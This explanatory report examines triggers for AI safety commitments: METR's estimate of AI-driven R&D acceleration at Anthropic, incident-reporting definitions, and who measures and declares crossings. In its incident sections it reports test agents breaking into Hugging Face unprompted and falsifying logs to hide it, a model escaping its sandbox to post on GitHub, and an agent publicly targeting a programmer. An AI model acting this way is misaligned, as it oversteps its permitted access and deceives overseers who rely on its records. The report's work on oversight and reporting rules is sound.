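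Anthropic also gave estimates in its system cards, the documents it publishes on each model's testing. According to Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, which leaves open whether it reached two. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says the card for Haiku 5.5 reported 1.7.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

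METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR's staff had worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included around 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

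METR asked whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it from speeding up further. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, records of algorithmic efficiency and staff surveys. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

The main index was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that the index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the later rate, Anthropic would make roughly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

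Infobae explains that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that with only public models, someone could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Including the internal models made that argument much harder to defend.

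Other reasonable methods gave different estimates. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analysis choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The first explanation would weaken the case that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, while the second would leave the higher estimate mostly unchanged.

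METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the staff on the project reached this view, though METR acknowledged that there was still disagreement within the team. A large speed-up was surprising to begin with, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and AI progress has depended heavily on growing compute.

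METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff said that AI mostly assisted human researchers instead of doing research on its own. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

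METR may have underestimated the acceleration if it gave too little weight to signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, or to cases where the index lagged behind models' practical effects. It may have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. The index also favours tasks whose answers a computer or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the speed-up might not extend to "messy" work that is harder to define. This is a form of basis risk, since Anthropic's threshold concerns capabilities in general.

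### Three meanings of a doubling

The figures of 1.9 and 80 percent can be compared with the threshold in three ways. If *s* is the current pace as a multiple of the past pace, and AI supplies 80 percent of the extra speed, then

pace with AI's contribution alone = 1 + 0.8 × (*s* − 1)

pace without AI = 1 + 0.2 × (*s* − 1)

At *s* = 1.9, AI's contribution alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times its past level. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.18 times its past level, so the actual pace is 1.61 times the pace without AI. All three results (1.9, 1.72 and 1.61) are below two.

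The next table shows how high *s* must be for each comparison to reach two. The last column is calculated by treating the upper half of METR's interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and holding the 80 percent share fixed.

| Comparison that must reach two | Value of *s* needed | Chance that *s* is at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| Current pace against past pace | 2.00 | 40% |
| Pace with AI's contribution alone against past pace | 2.25 | 20% |
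| Current pace against the present pace without AI | 2.67 | 4% |

All three values lie within METR's interval. The policy requires only that the doubling be plausibly "substantially attributable" to automation, not that AI's contribution alone double the pace. An 80 percent share would meet that requirement on almost any reading. The 1.72 figure is therefore useful for describing AI's effect, but it is the wrong number to compare with the threshold.

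A strict reading of the policy requires comparing the actual pace with the present pace without AI, because the "rate we'd expect" is one of its two baselines. This makes the threshold much harder to meet if the other causes of the speed-up are still contributing. If AI supplied only half of the extra speed, the actual pace would always be less than double the pace without AI, however large *s* became. If the other causes have faded since late 2025, the expected pace without AI would be back at its past level and an *s* of 2 would be enough.

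The baseline is also uncertain. METR's begins in March 2024, while the policy calls for the fastest extended pace before AI contributed significantly. If an earlier period covering three model generations was 20 percent faster than METR's baseline, the factor would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. The factor would rise if AI was already speeding up work during METR's baseline period, because the pace without that help would have been slower.

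A reader who settles all of this still has to decide how much certainty to require. The estimate of 1.9 is below two, but the upper end of the interval is well above it, and the policy does not specify which counts. With a 40 percent chance that the pace has at least doubled, it is worth treating the threshold as crossed if a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Most people who fear runaway AI progress would consider a miss far worse than that. This calculation accounts only for random error under METR's preferred method. Estimates across methods range from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider spread than the interval.

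When Anthropic revised the wording in July, it could have settled most of these points by naming the index, fixing the baseline dates, and stating whether unreleased models count and which end of the interval to use. A forecast that the next model would push the pace above two would also meet the first part of the test, so the threshold needs a rule for whose forecasts count.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed it

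Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, concluded from the report and the policy that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz). She said her colleagues had done the assessment and presented this conclusion as her own. Her conclusion is easiest to defend if a factor of about two counts as a doubling and the baseline is the past pace. METR found no evident bottlenecks, which also supports the last part of the test, that progress seems likely to accelerate further. However, METR was not confident in that finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

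Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded on the day of publication. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He neither accepted nor denied that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, its position under the policy, and new safety and security measures.

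NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that McCandlish is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer. Under the policy, that officer makes the judgement calls about how to interpret its terms. To its credit, Anthropic had invited METR in and given it data that could support an unwelcome finding. But the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, so the timing and wording of any declaration could affect a great deal of money.

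In August, before METR's findings appeared, Mowshowitz predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing. He also expected developers to respond to an obviously dangerous model that had stayed below the threshold. He wanted them to honour a threshold even when they thought a crossing should not count. Anthropic made its earlier revisions before METR reported, so they do not prove him right. A further change to the baseline or to the meaning of "double" before the company declares its position would be much stronger evidence for his prediction.

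### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

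Outsiders can compare the benchmark scores of released models and recalculate the trend from them. They cannot test the unreleased models that helped raise the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, retrace how METR arrived at 80 percent, or examine its analysis of the bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted. These gaps affect each part of the threshold: the size of the speed-up, its cause, and whether it is likely to grow.

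METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Publishing the data would therefore not have settled the matter, but it would have let other specialists try different methods and show how much the answer changed.

McCandlish conceded in his statement that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He gave two reasons for them: the material was commercially sensitive, and an account of exactly what was driving the speed-up could serve as a "roadmap" for other developers, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. The second reason is serious for details of training methods but weaker for summary figures, such as a range for AI's share under different assumptions, because a rival would learn little from them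 about how to train a better model.

A second qualified reader could check the full report without making it public. Mowshowitz endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and proposed that legislators ask for the complete version of METR's report. Anthropic has separately promised to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access, who could repeat the measurement for new models. Either check would help show whether the threshold had been met only if whoever carried it out could publish at least the resulting factor, its interval and the baseline used to calculate it.

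## Incident thresholds

An incident threshold depends on an event that has already happened, such as a model breaking into another company's computers. This is more concrete than whether Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, which depends on the choice of baseline and index. The event is also usually closer to the feared harm than a compute total or a test score, so basis risk tends to be lower. But someone first has to notice the event and report it, and the response may come after the damage.

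### What existing rules count as an incident

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. An AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

None of these includes a number, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the terms undefined or vague.

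California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour

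The law's best-known figures (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage) are in its definition of catastrophic risk. They set the scale for the second item and affect the fourth, which depends on the level of risk. A loss of control that injured one person would be reportable even though it reached neither figure. A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

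The law's whistleblower chapter has a slightly wider definition, which also covers weight theft that results only in property damage. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not widen the developer's duty to report.

The EU's rules for banks and other financial firms use more measurements and lower thresholds. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), a computer incident is major if it affects critical services and also meets one of two conditions. One is successful malicious access that may lead to data losses, as DORA Docs' *Incident classification* summarises it. The other is that the incident crosses at least two of several thresholds, which include:

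- more than 10 percent of the clients using a service, or more than 100,000 clients
- a duration of more than 24 hours
- effects in two or more EU countries
- costs and losses of more than €100,000
- damage to reputation, for which media coverage is sufficient

The regulation also requires a firm that cannot count the affected clients to estimate the number from comparable periods, so the firm cannot treat an unknown number as zero.

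For a few diseases, the World Health Organization's rules set no minimum level of harm. A country must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new influenza strain with human transmission. These triggers work because a single case is rare, recognisable and dangerous enough to justify a warning. An equivalent list for AI would need events that are just as easy to recognise.

### A stress test with ten incidents

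Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew on these and other rules to design a framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. **Cause.** If AI did not contribute to the incident, discard it.
2. **Scope.** If existing rules exclude the field, as some exclude military uses, discard it.
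3. **Immediate danger.** If a model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, its weights were stolen, or its developer lost control of it, escalate at once, even if no harm has followed.
4. **Pattern.** If recent incidents share a root cause, assess them as a group.
5. **Harm.** Identify the kind of harm and check whether its severity is at least 4 on a five-point scale.
6. **Spread.** Check whether containing the incident requires international coordination.
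7. **Irreversibility.** Check whether permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. **Near miss.** Check whether a narrowly averted incident revealed a weakness that may exist elsewhere.

The result is a decision to escalate the incident for international coordination, issue an alert so that countries can share information or offer support, or discard the incident.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
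| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored cyber-espionage using Claude; mass production of sexualised deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; Russian seeding of chatbots' training data with disinformation |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work |
| Discard (3) | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military targeting with AI; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

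The discarded cases were serious, but nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in the ricin plot, the military case was outside the scope, and in the shooting case AI was a possible means of detection rather than a cause.

The framework worked best on sudden, severe incidents in which AI had an identifiable role. The deepfake and psychological harm cases were less clear. Gomez and colleagues report that both passed the severity test once the assessors grouped many small harms together, but that neither reached level 4 in any single category by the scale's numerical descriptions. Two of the five escalations therefore relied on judgement, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently.

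The test also cannot provide a miss rate or a false-alarm rate, because it had no independent list of correct answers and its ten incidents were chosen to cover different dangers, not to represent reported incidents in general. It is more useful for showing where definitions fail.

### Four causes of under-detection

Many rules apply only after harm is confirmed. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer may discover the theft without ever learning what the thief does with them. California nevertheless requires developers to report such a theft only if it results in death or injury. Gomez and colleagues recommend triggers that apply before harm when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. Their third criterion applies before harm, as does the World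 Health Organization's list.

Rules also miss harm when they apply to each event separately. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image might rate only 2 or 3 for severity, but the total harm was far worse. California's catastrophic-risk figures apply to "a single incident", with no provision for adding incidents together. The remedy is to group events by common cause, as the EU's financial rules do. Under those rules, incidents count as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria. Firms must check for such patterns every month.

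A third problem is that some thresholds use legal terms that nobody can measure. To detect a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, a developer would have to list all the relevant obligations, decide what would breach each one and find signs of a breach in its own data. California's figures are easy to apply, but they are so high that a cyberattack that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall short of both. The financial thresholds are a workable compromise because a firm can usually count its clients and the hours of an outage.

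Finally, some harms continue without a clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A threshold based on the presence of such harm would always be met, while one that required a distinct event might never be. Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring the rate and responding when it rises abnormally, much as banks monitor fraud losses against a tolerated level.

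How small a rise the monitor can detect depends on the number of people checked. If *n* is that number and *r* is the normal rate, a simple alarm level is

alarm level = *n* × *r* + 3 × √(*n* × *r*)

The second term allows for random variation. For a normal rate of 0.07 percent, this gives:

| People checked each week | Expected cases | Alarm level | Rate at the alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 15 | 0.15% |
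| 100,000 | 70 | 95 | 0.095% |
| 1,000,000 | 700 | 779 | 0.078% |

With the smallest sample, the rate would have to double to reach the alarm level. Even with a large sample, a slow increase can go undetected if the developer keeps updating the normal rate. A rise of 2 percent a month would seldom set off the alarm in the last row, but it would double the rate in about three years. An alarm based only on change also won't go off if harm stays at its present level, however high that is, so a tolerated rate needs a fixed ceiling as well.

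This remedy is the furthest from use. Developers measure different things and publish occasional studies rather than continuous records. For example, OpenAI's risk factors overlap only partly with the "disempowerment potential" that Anthropic has measured in conversations with Claude. Until developers agree on categories and collect comparable data, each one in effect chooses its own normal rate.

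### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. The agents were running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and nobody had told them to attack another company. The breach is a good test of the definitions because it was a serious warning but caused limited financial harm and no physical injury.

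| Definition | Would the breach have met it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: serious incident | Probably not | No death, serious damage or irreversible disruption, though exposed personal data might raise a rights issue |
| California: weight theft, catastrophic harm or loss of control | No | No injury, and damage far below $1 billion |
| California: deception of the developer | Arguable | Unclear whether it showed materially increased catastrophic risk |
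| EU financial rules, if the victim had been a bank | Probably | Unauthorised access to important systems that could have led to data losses |
| World Health Organization's list | No | It covers only diseases |
| Gomez and colleagues' third criterion | Yes | The developer lost control, and no harm is necessary |

The result under the financial rules depends on the word "malicious", which awkwardly describes an agent trying to do well on a test. Crossing two of the other thresholds would lead to the same result. Media coverage would meet one, and the cost of the investigation could easily meet another.

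California's deception clause is the hardest to apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* for the Institute for Law & AI, and noted in July that the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to a Reuters account cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the agents tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. That strengthens the case for deception, though the clause requires deception of the developer, not just the victim.

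Sources also disagree about whether the exemption for tests covers OpenAI's evaluation. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena consider this debatable, and the exemption's wording supports them. It covers a test designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI was measuring hacking ability.

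The remaining requirement, materially increased catastrophic risk, is probably the hardest to meet. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks, but this one caused far less damage than the definition requires. Someone would have to show that it made a far larger attack more likely. Arnold and Llerena object that a reporting law should not require this knowledge in advance, since the purpose of a report is to provide it. They add that New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the gap extends beyond California.

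Even a mandatory report could have been brief, because California requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised totals. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach voluntarily, promised a technical report and brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour.

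In August OpenAI, which had paused some training after the Hugging Face breach, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident would cover conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The breach would almost certainly qualify. A day before disclosing it, OpenAI had reported that another model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. That escape might not qualify, because the model could have done this without breaking through anyone else's security, so a definition modelled on one incident can easily miss a different kind.

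### Who notices, and who reports

Gomez and colleagues argue that developers are usually the only ones who can see a danger before it causes harm, and also have the least reason to report it. Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to detect the intrusion and stopped it on its own, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in but not which company's models were responsible. OpenAI had records of the test but did not at first connect them to the break-in.

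A reporting system should therefore accept notices from both victims and developers and have someone compare them. California already lets members of the public report incidents. Some patterns can be detected only through other sources. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns in the stress test, which even complete records from every AI developer would not have revealed.

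Developers have less reason to report an incident when reporting it would hurt them. As with gaming, if outsiders are unlikely to discover that a developer hid an incident, the penalty has to be several times what the developer gains by hiding it. California's maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, so most of the deterrent would have to come from lawsuits and lost trust.

The number of reports can also be misleading. Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents a year. A careful one finds 80 and reports them all, while a careless one finds 20 and reports half. A threshold of 50 reports would trigger a response only against the careful developer. Arnold and Llerena point out a similar problem with making the duty to report depend on a company's own risk assessment. Without minimum requirements for the assessment, a company can avoid reporting by doing a poor assessment or none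 at all.

International aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame, so that people can describe mistakes without the investigation being used to punish them. A similar approach could help in AI by protecting developers from penalties when they report incidents promptly and penalising concealment heavily. The protection should not cancel their liability to victims. The comparison is limited because an aircraft near miss often has witnesses outside the airline, while an incident inside an AI laboratory may have no outside witnesses.

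No-blame reporting also conflicts with using reports as triggers. If a developer's own report automatically halts a valuable project, the developer has a reason not to report incidents, even if no one calls the halt a punishment. One solution is for the report to lead only to an investigation and a pause in the affected activity. A wider halt would then depend on what an outside investigator found, regardless of who reported the incident.

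Arnold and Llerena suggest further ways to reduce the burden, including confidentiality, a simple initial notice with details to follow, and anonymised, combined reports. Anonymised reports can help governments learn about a danger, but they cannot trigger a response from a particular developer.

### The US–China channel

Governments face the same problems when they decide what to tell each other. On 25 September 2026, the White House announced a channel between the United States and China for incidents involving "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the channel would carry rapid warnings of serious incidents, but a week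 later *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found that the threshold was still not public. Neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

The presidents then met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He did not mention an incident threshold. The written statements released after the talks left out even the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

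Experts who spoke to VOA in October proposed quite different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. A lower threshold would give earlier warning but would also require each government to reveal more about its companies' failures.

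Triolo also said that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires this, and that China has broad powers over its companies but no central, specialised AI safety body. Until such rules exist, a government could miss an incident that clearly met the agreed threshold because nobody had reported it. A short list of events that always require notice would suit the channel best, since officials could send a warning before they agreed on the damage or the cause.

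### A specimen clause

The clause below would produce many more reports than current law does, which is acceptable because most false alarms would lead only to a short notice and a brief pause. The clause would cover the Hugging Face breach without requiring proof of damage or intent.

> This clause applies to every model the developer has trained, including unreleased models and models under test. An incident is reportable, even if it causes no harm, if a model enters an outsider's computer system without permission, leaves the environment the developer has confined it to, or disables or deceives the developer's monitoring. It is also reportable if anyone copies a model's weights without permission, or if a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Behaviour that a test is designed to elicit is exempt only if its effects stay inside the test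 environment. Any other incident is reportable if it meets at least two of these conditions: it harms more than 10,000 people, lasts more than 24 hours, costs more than $1 million, or affects two or more countries. Incidents within six months that have the same apparent cause count as one, and their totals are added together. If the developer cannot establish a figure within three days, that condition counts as met. For each continuing harm in the annex, the measurer sets a normal rate and a ceiling every January. The harm is reportable if its weekly rate exceeds the ceiling or is more than three standard deviations above the normal rate. The ceiling may rise only if all parties agree. The developer must send the measurer a short notice within 24 hours of first suspecting a reportable incident and a full account within 15 days. Staff, victims and members of the public may also send notices.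 The developer must stop the affected activity until the measurer confirms that the cause is under control. Within 30 days, the measurer must investigate and decide whether the incident requires the wider response in the annex, regardless of who reported it. A developer that gives notice on time pays no penalty under this agreement for the incident itself, but remains liable to anyone it has harmed. If a developer conceals an incident, it must pay the fine in the annex and the wider response applies immediately.

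## Who measures, and who declares a crossing

The specimen clauses for compute, capability and incidents all rely on a measurer that the developer does not control. That role combines the jobs of producing the data, calculating the reading, and declaring when the reading has crossed the threshold.

| Trigger | Produces the data | Calculates the reading | Declares the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica's hurricane bond | US National Hurricane Center | AIR Worldwide | AIR Worldwide |
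| Argentina's GDP securities | INDEC | INDEC | Argentina's government, until a court overruled it |
| OpenAI's Critical level for cyber (Astra) | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's acceleration threshold | Anthropic | Anthropic and METR | Anthropic |

AIR could safely hold two of the jobs because it only had to apply a formula to someone else's figures. Who declares a crossing matters more when the declaration requires more judgement.

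### Committees with a stake

Credit default swaps often require judgement, because it can be unclear whether a borrower has defaulted. Until 2009 the two parties to each swap settled the question themselves, so holders of identical contracts could get different answers. Regional determinations committees now decide for the whole market.

A full committee has 15 voting members: ten dealers, which are the banks that make a market in the swaps, and five other investors, such as hedge funds and asset managers. Any market participant can submit a question with public evidence, such as a company announcement. If the committee finds that a default has occurred, an auction of the borrower's debt usually sets the payout, so the committee doesn't produce the data or calculate the payout itself.

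A finding of default requires 80 percent of the votes, or 12 out of 15. The ten dealers therefore need at least two of the five investors, and any four members can block a decision. A blocked question goes to three outside reviewers. Two of them can settle it if the committee was closely split, but all three must agree to overturn an answer that more than 60 percent of the committee supported.

The main complaint is that the rules let members vote on contracts they may hold themselves. In August 2014 the Americas committee had to decide whether Argentina had defaulted. One of its members was Elliott Management, a hedge fund whose lawsuit had led a New York court to block Argentina's payments. It is hard to justify giving a litigant a vote, although Elliott's made no difference to the result because the committee voted 15 to 0.

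The defence is that the firms that trade swaps understand them best, and that buyers and sellers of protection keep each other in check. The committees also publish how each firm voted. In 2024 a review by the law firm Linklaters, commissioned by the trade body ISDA, recommended adding independent members and explaining decisions more fully. A committee of AI developers would need independent members even more. Each developer might want a rival delayed, but any of them could be next, so they would share an interest in leniency.

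### Measuring Soviet tests from a distance

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop underground nuclear tests with yields above 150 kilotons. Each side estimated the other's yields from distant seismic stations and decided for itself whether the other had cheated.

Seismologists estimate a test's yield, *Y*, from the magnitude of the tremor it causes, but the relationship depends on the rock. Later research put it at roughly

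magnitude in Nevada = 3.92 + 0.81 × log10(*Y*)

magnitude in eastern Kazakhstan = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(*Y*)

The hot rock deep under the American site in Nevada absorbs more seismic energy than the old, cold rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. A 150-kiloton Soviet test therefore produced a magnitude of about 6.1, which an analyst using the Nevada formula would read as 470 kilotons. Even a lawful 50-kiloton test would appear to be about 170 kilotons. American agencies corrected for part of this bias from the late 1970s, but specialists disagreed about how large to make the correction.

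Random error made the problem worse. If estimates were accurate to within a factor of two with 95 percent confidence, about one in five tests at exactly 150 kilotons would be estimated at more than 200. The two governments had partly anticipated this and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. They had also agreed to exchange geological data and the yields of past tests for calibration, but only after ratification. The United States delayed ratification, partly because of doubts about verification, so the data that could have reduced those doubts stayed secret.

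In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a likely violation. Many seismologists thought the correction for geology was too small. The CIA revised its method in 1986, which lowered its estimates of Soviet yields. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the evidence consistent with Soviet compliance.

That year, each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. American scientists ran a cable down a hole near the bomb and recorded how fast the shock wave crushed it, which gave the yield to within a factor of about 1.3. At that precision, only about one in 60 tests at the limit would be measured above 200 kilotons. A 1990 protocol gave each side the right to take such measurements whenever the other planned a test above 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force that December, more than 16 years after the signing.

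On-site measurement left less room for dispute without requiring a neutral judge, because both governments could see the same instrument. For AI, the equivalent of the missing calibration data is a record of how a developer's earlier models scored on the same test, which a measurer should have before judging a new model. Verifying chips remotely raises a similar problem, since an inspector has to know what lawful activity looks like.

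### OpenAI, Microsoft and the declaration of AGI

Commercial partners can also argue over who declares a crossing. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, excluding artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and its own board was to decide when it had built one. OpenAI was therefore responsible for producing the data, interpreting the definition and making the declaration, and declaring AGI would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable models.

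A 2023 agreement reportedly added a second test, based on whether a system could generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. Microsoft had to approve any finding that a system met this test. Profit is easier to measure than general intelligence, but it is an odd proxy because a narrow product could earn that much, while a far more capable system might earn little if OpenAI chose not to sell it.

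In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first, while its rights to models and products would run until 2032 regardless. The companies did not announce how they would choose the panel or what it would be allowed to see. Under the published terms, the panel could review a declaration but not initiate one, so it protected Microsoft if OpenAI declared AGI wrongly but could not act if OpenAI achieved AGI without declaring it.

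The companies changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now run through 2030 regardless of its technical progress, up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Replacing the payment trigger with an end date and a cap was a sensible way for two businesses to end an argument about a definition. A safety commitment cannot use the same solution, because a date does not indicate whether a model is dangerous.

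### The outside measurers of AI

METR, which measured Anthropic's acceleration, began with less formal arrangements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes early pilots with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and calls for formal agreements guaranteeing access. By February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were giving METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning for the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

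METR is funded by donations. METR's *Featured Research* says that it accepts no compensation for assessing risks, though companies provide free access to models and the tokens to run them. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR has disclosed that these benefits give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies, that it shares a building with some of their staff, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with company employees. A few dozen organisations worldwide do this work, so qualified people with no such ties are hard to find.

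Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, so no developer can cut its budget. But the institute tests models by agreement with developers and has no legal power to demand access. Being part of the government may also give it a conflict of interest, because the government wants AI companies to invest in the country and signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025.

In the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. NPR reported at the time that no law required third-party evaluations or specified how extensive they should be, and that the EU's AI Act recommends them for large developers but does not require them.

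Illinois and California have been moving towards state-approved auditors. Fathom, a nonprofit, has promoted legislation for "independent verification organizations" to check AI companies' work. Licensing can let a state exclude unqualified auditors and punish dishonest ones. It does less to stop auditors from favouring the developers that hire them if each developer may still choose from the approved list, since auditors would then compete for clients much as credit rating agencies do.

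Without a legal mandate, developers also control the timetable. NPR found that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra in five business days and received four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, says that an independent assessment often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power".

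### Employee-like access

Embedded evaluators were supposed to change this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he runs, to giving an outside team ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and their training. The idea came partly from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the plan a "great idea" and said his company would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution cautioned that the arrangement would be "company-controlled" until the companies settled and published the details.

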